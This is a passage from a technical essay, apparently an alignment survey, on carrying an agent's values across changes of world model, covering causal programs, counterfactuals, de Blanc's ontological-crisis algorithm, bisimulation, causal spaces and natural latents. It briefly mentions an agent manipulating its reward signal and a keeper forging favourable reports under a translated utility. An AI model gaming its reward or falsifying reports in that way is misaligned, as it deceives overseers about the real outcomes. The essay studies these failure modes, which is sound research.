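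A program can therefore be as good a causal model as a set of equations, even if nobody has drawn its graph. Ibeling and Icard also give axioms for statements of the form "if these variables were set to these values, that would be true", and for combinations of such statements. The axioms are complete, meaning that any such statement that holds in every model follows from them. The main ones are that a variable takes the value we set it to, that every intervention has exactly one outcome, that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else (composition), and that there are no causal loops. These include all the principles about counterfactuals that a standard algorithm for inferring causal effects from data relies on.

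Completeness holds only for finite sets of assumptions. Suppose that X1 copies X2, X2 copies X3, and so on forever. Any finite number of these claims can be true together, but they cannot all be true, because an endless series of variables would then have to come before X1, and time has a beginning.

Deciding whether a statement in this logic can be true is NP-complete, so solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. Allowing infinitely many variables does not make the problem harder, since it is also NP-complete for finite causal models.

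It is much harder to tell whether one variable influences another in a given program. X influences Y if changing X would change Y under at least one setting of the other variables, and there are now infinitely many settings to check. Suppose Y records whether some other program has finished after X steps. Then X influences Y if and only if the other program eventually finishes, and no general method can determine that. Icard proves a similar result for direct causes. A search will eventually find an influence that exists, but may run forever if there is none. So for some programs, nobody can establish that a plan will leave the thing they value unaffected.

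The logic also lacks probabilities and quantifiers such as "all" and "some". One of Ibeling and Icard's examples is that, given the observed blips, if there had been five more aircraft, at least two would have been dangerously close to each other. A program can represent this situation, but the axioms do not yet cover reasoning about it with probabilities or quantifiers.

### A herd with an unknown number of calves

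We can now write the herd as a program in which births have no upper limit. The instruction flip(p) returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

```
births  := number of heads before the first tail
animals := 2 + births
order   := flip(1/2)
if order = 1 or animals <= 3 then chance := 1/2
                             else chance := 1/4
for i from 1 to animals: X[i] := flip(chance)
utility := X[1] + X[2] + ... + X[animals]
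```

The variable "order" equals 1 if the warden has a standing order that supplies feed for every animal. Without one, there is enough feed for only three animals, and every animal in a larger herd is less likely to be healthy. Setting the number of animals to two gives the original herd. The utility is a sum over whichever animals exist, so a calf counts as soon as it is born, without a variable reserved for it. This removes the obstruction of changing populations, at least within one model.

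Suppose one calf is born, the calf and the first animal are healthy, and the second animal is ill. What would have happened if there had been two more animals? Icard answers such questions in three steps taken from work on structural causal models. We condition the program on what we observed, intervene, and run the altered program. In Icard's example, students sit an exam, and we ask whether everyone would have had a pencil if there had been five more students. The intervention replaces the number of students, N, with N + 5. For the herd, we replace 3 with 5.

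The three existing animals keep their luck. We can think of flip(p) as drawing a hidden number between 0 and 1 and returning 1 if it is below p. A healthy animal's number was below 1/2, so if the chance of health fell to 1/4, the animal would still be healthy with probability one half. The two additional animals get new numbers. The expected results are:

| What the warden values | Actual herd | Two more, with the order | Two more, without the order | Two more, order unknown |
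|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total health | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Average health | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Total health of the three actual animals | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If nobody knows about the order, a warden who values total health should wish there had been two more animals, whereas one who values average health should be glad there were not. The first warden's original utility function, u(s) = s, is compatible with either view, because the total in a herd of exactly two is always twice the average, so both utility functions rank every plan the same way. In the open-universe model, unlike the old one, someone has to choose whether to write the last line of the program as a sum or an average, and nothing else in the program supports one choice over the other.

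Each option also has a technical problem. An average would divide by zero for an empty herd, so it needs a special rule for that case. A total can have an infinite expected value, for example if the probability of k births is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Curing the first animal would then not change the expected total.

Evidence can help answer the causal part of the question. The probability that all five animals in a herd of five are healthy is 1/32 with the order and 1/1,024 without it, so seeing such a herd would raise the probability of the order from 1/2 to 32/33. But records of herds with three or fewer animals would leave it at 1/2, because the order affects only larger herds. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that this problem is general. Without further assumptions, data cannot settle questions about unseen combinations of objects, even questions that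 involve no intervention. The paper gives criteria for when a graph of the relations between objects supplies enough assumptions, and it tests a learning method on simulated traffic with varying numbers of cars, signals and pedestrians.

### Languages with counterfactuals built in

A counterfactual compares two runs of a program that share the same random numbers. In many languages, the user has to set this up by hand. Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019) complain in *MultiVerse* that existing methods require people to modify their models and create several versions of them. Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021) add an operator that does this automatically in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*. Their language stores each variable's definition and evaluates it only when needed, so replacing one definition changes everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

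In an example from Tavares and colleagues, a player picks the number 1, the program draws a number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. If the player lost, the program must have drawn 3, 4, 5 or 6. If the player had picked 4, they would have won with three of these four draws, so the probability that 4 would have won is 3/4. One can use the same operator to ask whether a slower driver in a simulated car crash would still have hit the pedestrian. Tavares and colleagues note that causal graphs correspond to programs without loops or branches, which is why a graph cannot represent an unknown number of variables.

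Other work extends these ideas to logic programs, which consist of rules instead of instructions. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) defines interventions for two families of probabilistic logic programs, one of which is ProbLog. An earlier method answers counterfactual questions in ProbLog by making two copies of the program, one for the evidence and one for the intervention. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) proposes a more efficient alternative.

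Unknown objects are also becoming easier to reason about. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) represents them with a few generic names. The number of names equals the deepest nesting of "all" and "some" in the model's rules. For instance, a rule about every pair of animals needs two generic names besides the names of the animals already known.

### Which animal is number 7?

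The last row of the table, about the three actual animals, requires us to know which of the five hypothetical animals they are. This is easy in the herd program, because the additional animals are numbers 4 and 5. It is harder in simulations where animals or people are born during the run. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, discuss disease models that simulate each person separately, most of which draw every random number from one stream. If a vaccine prevents one death and the survivor uses an extra number, everyone later in the stream gets numbers that would have gone to someone else. A purely beneficial vaccine can then appear to increase disease.

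Their solution gives each kind of decision its own stream and each person a "slot", a fixed position in the list of random numbers. The simulation draws a newborn's slot using one of a parent's random numbers. Numbering newborns in order of birth would not work, since the two runs may have different numbers of births. Two newborns occasionally get the same slot, and if they are born at the same step, they start with identical properties. Adding more slots makes this rarer but requires more random numbers. In some applications, the method cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

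The slots act as a rule for deciding who counts as the same person in both runs. A child born to the same parent at the same step counts as the same person, but if the intervention delays the birth by one step, the child will usually get a different slot and count as someone else. Tavares and colleagues face a similar problem when an intervention changes which branch of a program runs, because the two runs may then contain different variables. They match variables by their place in the program's structure.

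Both solutions assume that the two runs come from the same program. Suppose that the warden's program generates calves mother by mother, and an inspectorate's program generates animals pen by pen. Animal 7 in the inspectorate's program might be the first calf of animal 2 in the warden's, but we can't tell this from the records of origin. Matching objects between programs is hardest when the unknown objects are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves all probabilities unchanged. In the models of *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (Carbonetto, Kisyński and colleagues, 2005), every unknown object is exchangeable, and a query can refer only to "some" or "all" of them, not to a particular one.

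If two programs each contain five exchangeable animals, there are 5! = 120 equally good ways to match the animals in one with those in the other. As with two animals, a wrong matching matters to the second warden but not to one who values the total or the average.

Open-universe models add the ability to treat what a name refers to as uncertain. Suppose the second warden's animal is called Bess and has a worn ear tag. If Bess has a 0.8 probability of being a particular healthy animal in the other program and a 0.2 probability of being a particular ill one, the expected utility is 0.8. We give each possible map a probability rather than choosing one, and evidence can improve these probabilities. According to Russell, an open-universe model that works out which academic citations refer to the same paper made between a third and a half as many errors as the database CiteSeer on four test sets.

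Without an ear tag or similar evidence, Bess is equally likely to be any of the five animals, so the second warden's expected utility is the herd's average health. That average doesn't help decide which animal should get the keeper's single dose of medicine, just as averaging didn't help in the coarse model.

### Different programs with the same behaviour

Ibeling and Icard call two programs weakly equivalent if they give the same values when nobody intervenes. This is much weaker than equivalence. For example, a program that determines X1 and X2 separately can be weakly equivalent to one that determines X1 and D (whether the animals match) and computes X2 from them, even though the two give different values under interventions on X1.

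Even full equivalence does not define abstraction, because it requires both programs to have the same variables. Lorenz and Tull allow different variables, but they work mainly with finite sets and diagrams with a fixed number of wires, so a herd that can grow without limit falls outside their main framework. *An Algebraic Framework for Hierarchical Probabilistic Abstraction* (2025) describes earlier research on abstraction between probabilistic programs that uses predicate abstraction, which keeps only the truth or falsity of chosen statements about a program's state, and distributional soundness, which requires the two programs' probability distributions to be consistent. But matching distributions is not enough once someone intervenes, as the herd with the partial visitor showed.

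*Heads or Tails* (2025) considers interventions. It proposes that a computer simulates something for an observer if the observer's model of that thing is a causal abstraction of the computer. The paper illustrates this proposal but does not argue for it. Because it relies on existing definitions of causal abstraction, it does not explain how to match objects that a program creates as it runs.

A definition for programs would have to settle cases like the following. Suppose the inspectorate's program keeps the number of animals but doesn't represent individual animals. Instead, it draws one random number u between 0 and 1 and uses it to look up the total in a table of cumulative probabilities. For any number of animals we set, with or without the standing order, both programs give the same distribution of totals.

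The two programs still disagree about the two additional animals. With the order in place, three animals and a total of 2 imply that u was between 0.5 and 0.875. With five animals, values of u from 0.5 to 0.8125 give a total of 3, and values from 0.8125 to 0.875 give 4. The expected total is therefore 3 + 0.0625/0.375, or about 3.17, whereas the detailed program gives exactly 3. No experiment on totals could show which answer is right. A warden can use either program to decide how many animals to buy, but the programs give different answers about how much better off an actual herd would have been.

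Programs also help the third warden, who objects to sedation. A program can loop over the days of a treatment until the animal recovers, recording whether the animal was sedated each day, and nobody has to specify the number of days in advance. The utility function can then depend on the whole record, but only if the program writes it on its variable tape. If the treatment appears only on the work tape, a program that sedates the animal can be equivalent to one that does not, as long as both write the same final state of health.

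## Can values be carried over by matching how two systems behave over time?

The third warden objects to sedation even when it leaves no trace, so comparing final states cannot capture this objection. A natural fix is to compare two models step by step and look for a matching under which they keep behaving alike.

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives an early algorithm of this kind for finite state models. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. Both the move and the reading can be random. An n-state model therefore consists of an n × n table of transition probabilities, Tˣ, for each action x, and one table of reading probabilities, A. The old and new models must have the same possible actions and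 readings, which de Blanc treats as fixed by the agent's body.

The utility function is defined on the old model's states. To carry it over, the algorithm needs a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. It also uses a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The steps are as follows:

1. Start with random maps.
2. For each action and each new state, translate the state with φ, apply the action in the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. Compare this with the new model's own prediction.
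3. Do the same with the two models' roles exchanged.
4. Compare each state's sensor reading with the reading that the other model gives for its translation.
5. Add up the discrepancies, and keep making small changes to the maps for as long as the total falls.
6. Give each new state the average utility of the old states to which φ sends it. This is the function U∘φ.

With subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the total to minimise is

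Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the tables' columns. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the table sizes incompatible, so the formula here follows its prose.)

### A corridor with one more cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table below shows the best map from ten runs. The last column adds a different goal for comparison.

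| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right-hand end. No exact match is possible, because the old corridor is one step shorter. For example, moving right from the new second cell leads to the new third cell. The translated prediction goes from the old second cell to the old third, which φ⁻¹ maps to the new third cell with probability 0.283 and to the new fourth with probability 0.715. This prediction adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the total.

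De Blanc notes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is less accurate for the middle cell, which returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and otherwise almost always ends up as one of its neighbours. The right-hand end is easy to translate as a goal because it has its own sensor reading. The old second cell has no sensor reading of its own, and an agent that wanted to stand there would now count its goal as half satisfied when it stood in the middle of the corridor.

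De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally feasible for large models. The search also found several local optima, so a single run can stop at a poor map. The paper leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and replaced sensors or motors. Defining utility over sensor readings would avoid the problem of carrying values over, since these readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent may manipulate it.

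The requirement that the models share actions helps with the herd. Two equally detailed models could be matched correctly or with the animals swapped, and the names of states cannot show which map is correct, because de Blanc wants φ to depend only on the models' structure. But if one shared action treats the first animal and another treats the second, the swapped map predicts that the wrong animal recovers, and its total is infinite. If the only action is to feed both animals, the two maps score equally well. Shared actions thus bring knowledge of what vets can do into the matching, whereas earlier it had to come from outside the theory.

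### Bisimulation

De Blanc's criterion is a softened version of bisimulation, which computer scientists use to decide when two systems behave in the same way. A labelled transition system is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with, for example, an action or an event. *Higher-order bialgebraic semantics* (2024) defines a bisimulation as a matching between the states of two such systems that preserves and reflects transitions. If s is matched with t, then for every arrow from s to some s′, there must be an arrow with the same label from t to some t′ that is matched with s′, and the same must hold for every arrow from t. If states also have visible readings, matched states must have the same reading.

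Bisimulation is stricter than requiring the same sequences of events. Suppose that at one clinic a vet examines an animal and can then either operate or prescribe rest. At another, the choice of examination room determines which of the two is available. Both clinics allow "examine, operate" and "examine, rest", but no bisimulation matches them, because only the first has a state after the examination in which both options remain open. That difference matters to a planner who can choose the treatment after the examination.

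A bisimulation need not be a function. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) gives a two-state and a three-state system whose states behave alike, although no function in either direction respects the transitions. Suppose one staff rota alternates between two keepers, another rotates among three, and all the keepers do the same work. After two days the first rota is back where it started and the second is not, so no function between them respects the transitions. Yet matching every state of one with every state of the other is a bisimulation. Merging the matched states within a single system gives a smaller system that behaves identically. Here each rota shrinks to a single state, which no longer shows who is working, so a value that depends on a particular keeper's working day would be lost.

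When transitions are random, two states match only if they have the same probability of moving into each group of matched states. Suppose each ill animal recovers overnight with probability one half, healthy animals stay healthy, and the only visible reading is the visitor's report. From either (1,0) or (0,1), the probability that both animals are healthy the next day is one half. We can therefore merge these two states, as the inspectorate's model does.

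We can now add a labelled action that cures the first animal. At (1,0) it changes nothing, so the chance of a favourable report stays at 0.5, but at (0,1) it leaves both animals healthy and raises the chance to 0.9. A bisimulation must then keep the two states apart, which preserves what the second warden values. However, bisimulation compares futures, so it can discard a difference as soon as nobody can act on it or observe it. Once the keeper has used the only dose of the cure, (1,0) and (0,1) behave alike, and a bisimulation may merge them even though this warden still prefers one to the other.

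### What counts as a step

Erik Jenner, an AI alignment researcher, describes the general pattern in *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*. A coalgebra is a function α that sends each state in a set X to whatever one step returns, written F(X). The choice of F decides what that is:

| One step returns | Kind of system | What an abstraction must determine |
|---|---|---|
| a state | deterministic | the next coarse state |
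| a set of states | transition system | the possible next coarse states |
| a probability distribution over states | random process | the probability of each next coarse state |
| one such distribution for each action | a random process with an agent | the same, for every action |
| a fixed label | image classifier | the correct label |

F also specifies how to apply a function f to the result of a step. For a set, we apply f to each member, and for a distribution, we add up the probabilities of the states that f merges. An abstraction from a detailed system α to a coarse one β is then a function f with

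β(f(x)) = F(f)(α(x)) for every state x.

A function that simplifies a system's states is called a coalgebra morphism if taking a step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then taking a step. This is another commuting square, with time steps in place of the causal mechanisms that natural transformations compare. For transition systems, *Categories and all that* (2014) proves that a function is a coalgebra morphism exactly when the relation that pairs each state with its image is a bisimulation.

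An algebra goes in the opposite direction, from F(X) to X. Addition, for example, sends a pair of numbers to one number. Keeping only whether each number is odd or even gives an abstraction of addition, because that is enough to tell whether the sum is odd or even. According to Jenner, one equation covers prediction, arithmetic and classification, and F specifies which task the abstraction has to support.

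However, the equation is far too easy to satisfy. Jenner's *Research agenda* points out that the complete system is an abstraction of itself, and that merging all its states into a single state that never changes also gives an abstraction. Jenner proposes requiring an abstraction to be small and to predict the outputs we care about, but concedes that much of the difficulty is in making those two requirements precise. For value translation, one way to make them precise is to have each step also return the current state's utility. The one-state abstraction then fails unless all states are equally good, and no abstraction can merge the second warden's two states, even after the last dose. As with the earlier frameworks, somebody has to write down the utility function first. *Coalgebraic Tools for Bisimilarity and Decorated Trace Semantics* (2015) observes more generally that different choices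 of F yield different notions of equivalent behaviour.

Jenner lists three further gaps. Most useful abstractions are only approximately right, several detailed steps often correspond to one coarse step, and describing a computation purely as states and steps discards part of how it was represented. Engineers have partial answers to the first two. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that control theorists use "simulation functions" to measure how close the outputs of a system and its simplified version stay over time. A bound on the difference between the outputs also limits the error in a utility function that changes gradually with the output. The bound does not help the third warden, whose utility drops from 1 to 0 with a single dose. Some versions of bisimulation address the second gap by matching one step with a run of several, provided that nothing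 visible changes along the way. These versions can therefore skip over a sedation only if sedation does not count as visible.

### Two ways to recover

Suppose an ill animal can recover in two ways, and nothing about the healthy animal reveals which of them occurred.

| Course of events | End state | Third warden's utility | Labels if sedation is matched | Labels if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
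| ill, sedated, healthy | healthy | 0 | "sedate" | "treat" |
| ill, rested, healthy | healthy | 1 | "rest" | "treat" |

A map between end states sends "healthy" to the same state in both rows, so any utility function we carry across with it gives both courses the same value. A bisimulation may also match the two end states, since the animal behaves the same from then on. The two courses then differ only in the labels on their arrows. If both models label these "sedate" and "rest", every course of events in one has a counterpart in the other with the same labels in the same order. We can then define the third warden's utility on sequences of labels and apply it unchanged to the other model, for treatments of any length. If the other model labels both arrows "treat", it cannot represent what this warden cares about.

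We could record the relevant history in the state instead of assigning values to sequences. One extra bit records whether an animal has ever had the drug, but a warden who counts doses needs a counter with no upper limit. If the bit affects no later event or reading, a bisimulation may merge the states that differ only in that bit. De Blanc's criterion is safer here because it compares predictions about hidden states as well as readings. If both models have the bit, "sedate" and "rest" lead to different states in each, and a map that mixes those states scores worse. If the new model lacks the bit, the best map φ sends its single "healthy" state to the old model's two "healthy" states with probability one half each. Every recovery then has a value of 0.5, whether or not anyone used the drug.

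*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) builds history into a causal model. It represents a process, such as an organisation's handling of a case, as a series of event variables, each of which depends on all earlier events, so no separate variable has to track the state. Causal models usually let an intervention override any dependence, but here interventions may only produce sequences that the real process could produce. For the herd, this would exclude a record in which a dead animal receives its next dose.

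Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, use equations that compute each variable's next value from the previous values, so an intervention must include the step at which a variable is set. If the equations allow several next values, the possible courses of events form a tree. With finitely many variables, these models can simulate any computer whose tape has a fixed length, and with infinitely many, any Turing machine. The proof for the fixed tape needs an unusual bisimulation, in which we have to know the head's moves so far to match the two systems' states. This is because the causal model numbers the tape's cells relative to the position of the machine's reading head, so a given variable stands for different cells at different times. For example, when the head's moves have shifted the tape by three places, variable X2 holds the content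 of cell 5.

The same situation could arise in value translation. Suppose an inspector's model has a variable for "the animal in front of me" and others for the animals one pen to the left, two pens to the left, and so on. The variable that matches the second warden's animal changes as the inspector moves, so a map can identify it only by taking the inspector's past movements into account.

### When there is no next step

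Everything so far requires a next step, which continuous time doesn't have because there is always another moment between any two. A modeller can choose some moments and draw a graph with a variable for each, but the choice affects the answer. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated tumour that a treatment shrinks by 60%. The tumour then grows back along its old curve, ten time units late, and settles at the same size as before. The treatment therefore appears to have a large benefit if a trial measures early and almost none if it measures late. It changed the tumour's state but not its dynamics, the rules by which it grows. Steele and colleagues argue that a lasting effect requires an intervention on those rules, which a graph of measurements at chosen times does not represent. A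 patient who values a lasting cure therefore values something about the rules of growth.

Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, drop structural equations. Their generalised structural equation model is any function that takes a setting of the background conditions and an intervention and returns a set of possible outcomes. The only requirement is that the outcomes agree with the intervention. When modelling a system of differential equations, they use one variable for each quantity at each moment, and the outcomes are the trajectories that obey the equations wherever nobody intervenes.

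One of their examples is an electrical circuit in which the charge on a capacitor follows 4 − 4cos(t/2). The capacitor breaks if the charge exceeds 6, which happens just after time 4. The equations give these results:

| Intervention | Range of the charge afterwards | Does the capacitor break? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 8 | yes |
| set the charge to 0 at time 4 | −1.4 to 9.4 | yes |
| hold the current at 0 from time 3 to time 4 | 3.7 to 4.3 | no |
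| set the current to 0 at time 4 | 2.3 to 5.7 | no |

The seemingly obvious remedy of removing all the charge makes the later swings larger, because the current keeps flowing. Whether the capacitor ever breaks depends on the whole trajectory. The outcome of such a model is a whole trajectory, so a utility function can refer directly to whether the capacitor ever breaks.

Generalised models can also distinguish between interventions that lead to the same final state. In a game with two shells, one of which hides a dollar, Suzy turns over a shell and the house then turns over the other. Both shells always end up turned over, but Suzy wins only if she chose the right one, so no structural equation can compute her winnings from the shells' final positions. A generalised model assigns different winnings to the two interventions. It could also give the third warden different utilities for two interventions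 that leave the animal in the same condition. Structural equations would need an extra variable for the choice, which Peters and Halpern regard as redundant because the intervention already describes the choice. This method works only for interventions from outside the model, though. If a keeper within the model sedates an animal, the outcome itself has to include the sedation.

A warden might object only to recoveries that sedation caused, but causation is hard to define in continuous time. In another of Peters and Halpern's examples, a room starts at 20 degrees and cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time while the heater is off, reaching 18 degrees at time 20. Having the heater on for any period would have left the room warmer, yet under the standard definition, the heater's being off during a period never counts as a cause of the final temperature. The definition requires a cause to contain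 nothing superfluous, and every period contains a shorter one that would also have made a difference. Single moments do qualify in this model, because a heater switched on at one moment can stay on for a while. Finding a definition that generally works well for infinitely many variables remains an open problem. The same difficulty would arise for a sedative that drips in continuously.

This generality means giving up the graph, so the usual rules for calculating causal effects from graphs do not apply. Other work tries to keep the graphs. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) develops such rules for a large class of random processes in continuous time, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines interventions on random processes in order to estimate how effects unfold. *Abstract Simulation of Reaction Networks* (2026) shows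 that the standard way of abstracting a continuous simulation of chemical reactions can fail to capture what causes what. For example, if A turns into B and B into C, all three are present after any interval, however short, so the order in which they arose is lost. The paper proposes a different continuous description whose abstractions preserve causality.

### Causal spaces

Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, start from a probability space, which consists of possible outcomes, events and a probability for each event. They assume that each outcome has many components, such as a value for every moment, and they add a causal kernel for every set of components. This is a table, possibly infinite, that gives the probability of every event for each way of setting those components. The two axioms are that the probabilities stay the same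 if nobody sets anything, and that components someone sets take the values chosen for them.

Because the kernels are given directly, without solving equations, causal loops cause no trouble. In an example about the rice market, supply and price affect each other. One kernel gives an average price of 4,500 won per kilogram if the government holds supply at 3 million tonnes, and another gives an average supply of 4 million tonnes if it fixes the price at 6,000 won.

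Their example in continuous time is Brownian motion, a random path that starts at 0 and whose variance equals the elapsed time. Suppose someone sets its value to 0 at time 1. The path jumps to 0 and wanders on from there, but its past is unaffected, so its variance at time ½ is still ½. If we instead learn that the path happened to be at 0 at time 1, we also learn about its past, and the variance at time ½ falls to ¼. No structural causal model can represent this process moment by moment, because an equation for the value at time 1 would need a direct cause, and for any earlier moment we pick as that cause, some moment between it and time 1 screens it off.

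The outcomes in a causal space are whole histories, which seems ideal for the third warden. But when a space has a component for every moment in a continuum, each of its events can depend on only countably many of those moments. "Not sedated at any moment" depends on all of them, so it isn't assigned a probability. If every sedation lasts for some stretch of time, it is enough to check the times that can be written as fractions of an hour, because every stretch contains one. *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2024) avoids moment-by-moment components by treating the whole path of a quantity over an interval as the value of one variable.

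Park and colleagues leave counterfactuals mostly to future work. If two programs agree about every intervention, they correspond to the same causal space, even if they disagree about how an actual herd would have fared, as the warden's and the inspectorate's did. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) adds the missing information by pairing each factual outcome with a counterfactual one. The two outcomes can be independent, fully synchronised or anything in between.

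### Maps between causal spaces

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) defines transformations from one causal space to another. In each transformation, ρ assigns detailed components to coarse ones, and κ maps each detailed outcome to a probability distribution over coarse outcomes. A coarse component's value may depend only on the detailed components that ρ assigns to it. Much like an exact transformation, the transformation must reproduce the coarse probabilities with and without interventions.

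In their example, X1 and X2 are independent random numbers, Y1 = 3X1 + X2 + U1 and Y2 = X2 + U2, where U1 and U2 are independent noise terms, each with variance 1. The coarse model keeps X = X1 + X2 and Y = Y1 + 2Y2. The weight of 2 makes Y equal to 3X1 + 3X2 plus noise with variance 5, so the effect of an intervention depends only on X. With a weight of 1, Y would be 3X1 + 2X2 plus noise, and two interventions that give the same X could have different effects.

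In the herd example, adding X1 and X2 is a transformation of causal spaces, and like every earlier version of this map, it loses what the second warden values. Causal spaces have no equations or graph, but a map between them must still respect a division into components. Buchholz and colleagues explain that the interventions on two spaces can correspond only if the map preserves some notion of variables, because people intervene on variables.

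Transformations can also add detail, which abstraction maps cannot. An agent that learns of new variables can embed its old model in a larger one and infer the new variables from the old. But Buchholz and colleagues show that embedding a model and then simplifying it may not give a valid transformation, even when each step is valid. (Two steps always combine if the first is an abstraction.)

The herd shows how this could change a value. Suppose a keeper's model contains only X1 and the report Y. We embed it in the full model by inferring X2, then simplify to the total S, which the first warden values. When the first animal is healthy, the second is healthy with probability 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.64, if the report is favourable, and with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, if it is unfavourable. The first warden's utility, carried back to the keeper's model, is therefore 1.64 with a favourable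 report and 1.17 with an unfavourable one. A keeper who planned with these numbers would forge favourable reports, although forging a report does not improve the second animal's health.

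## When is one agent's concept guaranteed to exist in another agent's model?

The maps described so far each connect two particular models, and we have to examine both models to tell whether a good map exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask which concepts an agent can count on finding in every model that predicts the same observations, including models the agent has never seen.

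This work grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, and notes that such summaries are often small. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* illustrates it with a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies an observer's uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time the only facts about the starting state that still help with prediction are the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. These quantities are the same for a physicist, an alien or a superintelligence, because which facts remain useful is a property of the gas.

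*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the empirical claim that many different minds learn similar abstractions from the mathematical claim that natural abstractions consist of information repeated across many parts of a system. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems develop the mathematical claim and show when a concept in one agent's model must also exist in another's.

### Entropy, mediation and redundancy

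The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain it is. If the variable takes its values with probabilities p, its entropy is

H = Σ p log₂(1/p) bits.

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and the herd's total, S, has 1.5 bits. The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the average entropy left in A once we know B. Knowing the first animal's health leaves two equally likely totals, so H(S | X1) = 1 bit. If H(A | B) = 0, then B determines A. The mutual information of two variables, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), is how much knowing one reduces the entropy of the other, on average.

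Now suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, O1 and O2. Each of these can be a large record, such as a day of video. Wentworth and Lorell define two properties that a latent variable may have:

- A latent is a mediator if O1 and O2 are independent given its value. The error is the mutual information that remains between them, I(O1; O2 | latent).
- A latent is redundant if each observable fixes it on its own. The errors are H(latent | O1) and H(latent | O2).

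The unknown bias of a die is a mediator between rolls, because we can learn about one roll from another only by learning about the bias. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because we can identify the colour from any patch. A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is very nearly a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of the gas, because we can measure it in either chunk and the chunks' detailed states are otherwise unrelated.

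If the two observables are the animals themselves, the total S has neither property. Knowing one animal's health leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about S, and once we know that S = 1, either animal's health reveals the other's. Suppose instead that the observables are reports from 100 visitors in the morning (O1) and another 100 in the afternoon (O2), each with the original visitor's probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of reporting favourably. Given S, the two batches are independent. About 10, 50 or 90 reports in each batch will be favourable, so either batch leaves less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about S. The total is therefore an approximate natural latent over the reports.

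### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is redundant, then M determines R. With two observables and no errors, the proof takes three steps:

1. Since R is redundant, we can compute it as f1(O1) or as f2(O2), and the two answers always agree.
2. Fix a value of M. O1 and O2 are then independent, so f1(O1) and f2(O2) are independent too.
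3. Two variables that are independent and always equal must be constant. If each takes some value with probability p, both take it with probability p² by independence and with probability p because they are equal. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1.

Each value of M therefore allows only one value of R. Intuitively, this is because O1 and O2 both carry the information in R, and all the information they share has to pass through M.

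The theorem also tolerates errors. Learning O1 as well as M would leave at most H(R | O1) of uncertainty about R, so

H(R | M) ≤ H(R | O1) + I(R; O1 | M).

The last term is at most what O1 reveals about R and O2 together, which is the mediation error plus a remainder no larger than H(R | O2). Hence

H(R | M) ≤ I(O1; O2 | M) + H(R | O1) + H(R | O2).

Wentworth and Lorell write this bound as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, using the larger of the two redundancy errors.

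In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median result, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. All biases are equally likely beforehand. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. The first batch's median can be computed from that batch and almost always inferred from the second. Much doubt remains only when the bias is close to one half, so the average uncertainty about the first median given the second batch is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines the first median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the error for the first batch is zero. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

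### A guarantee in both directions

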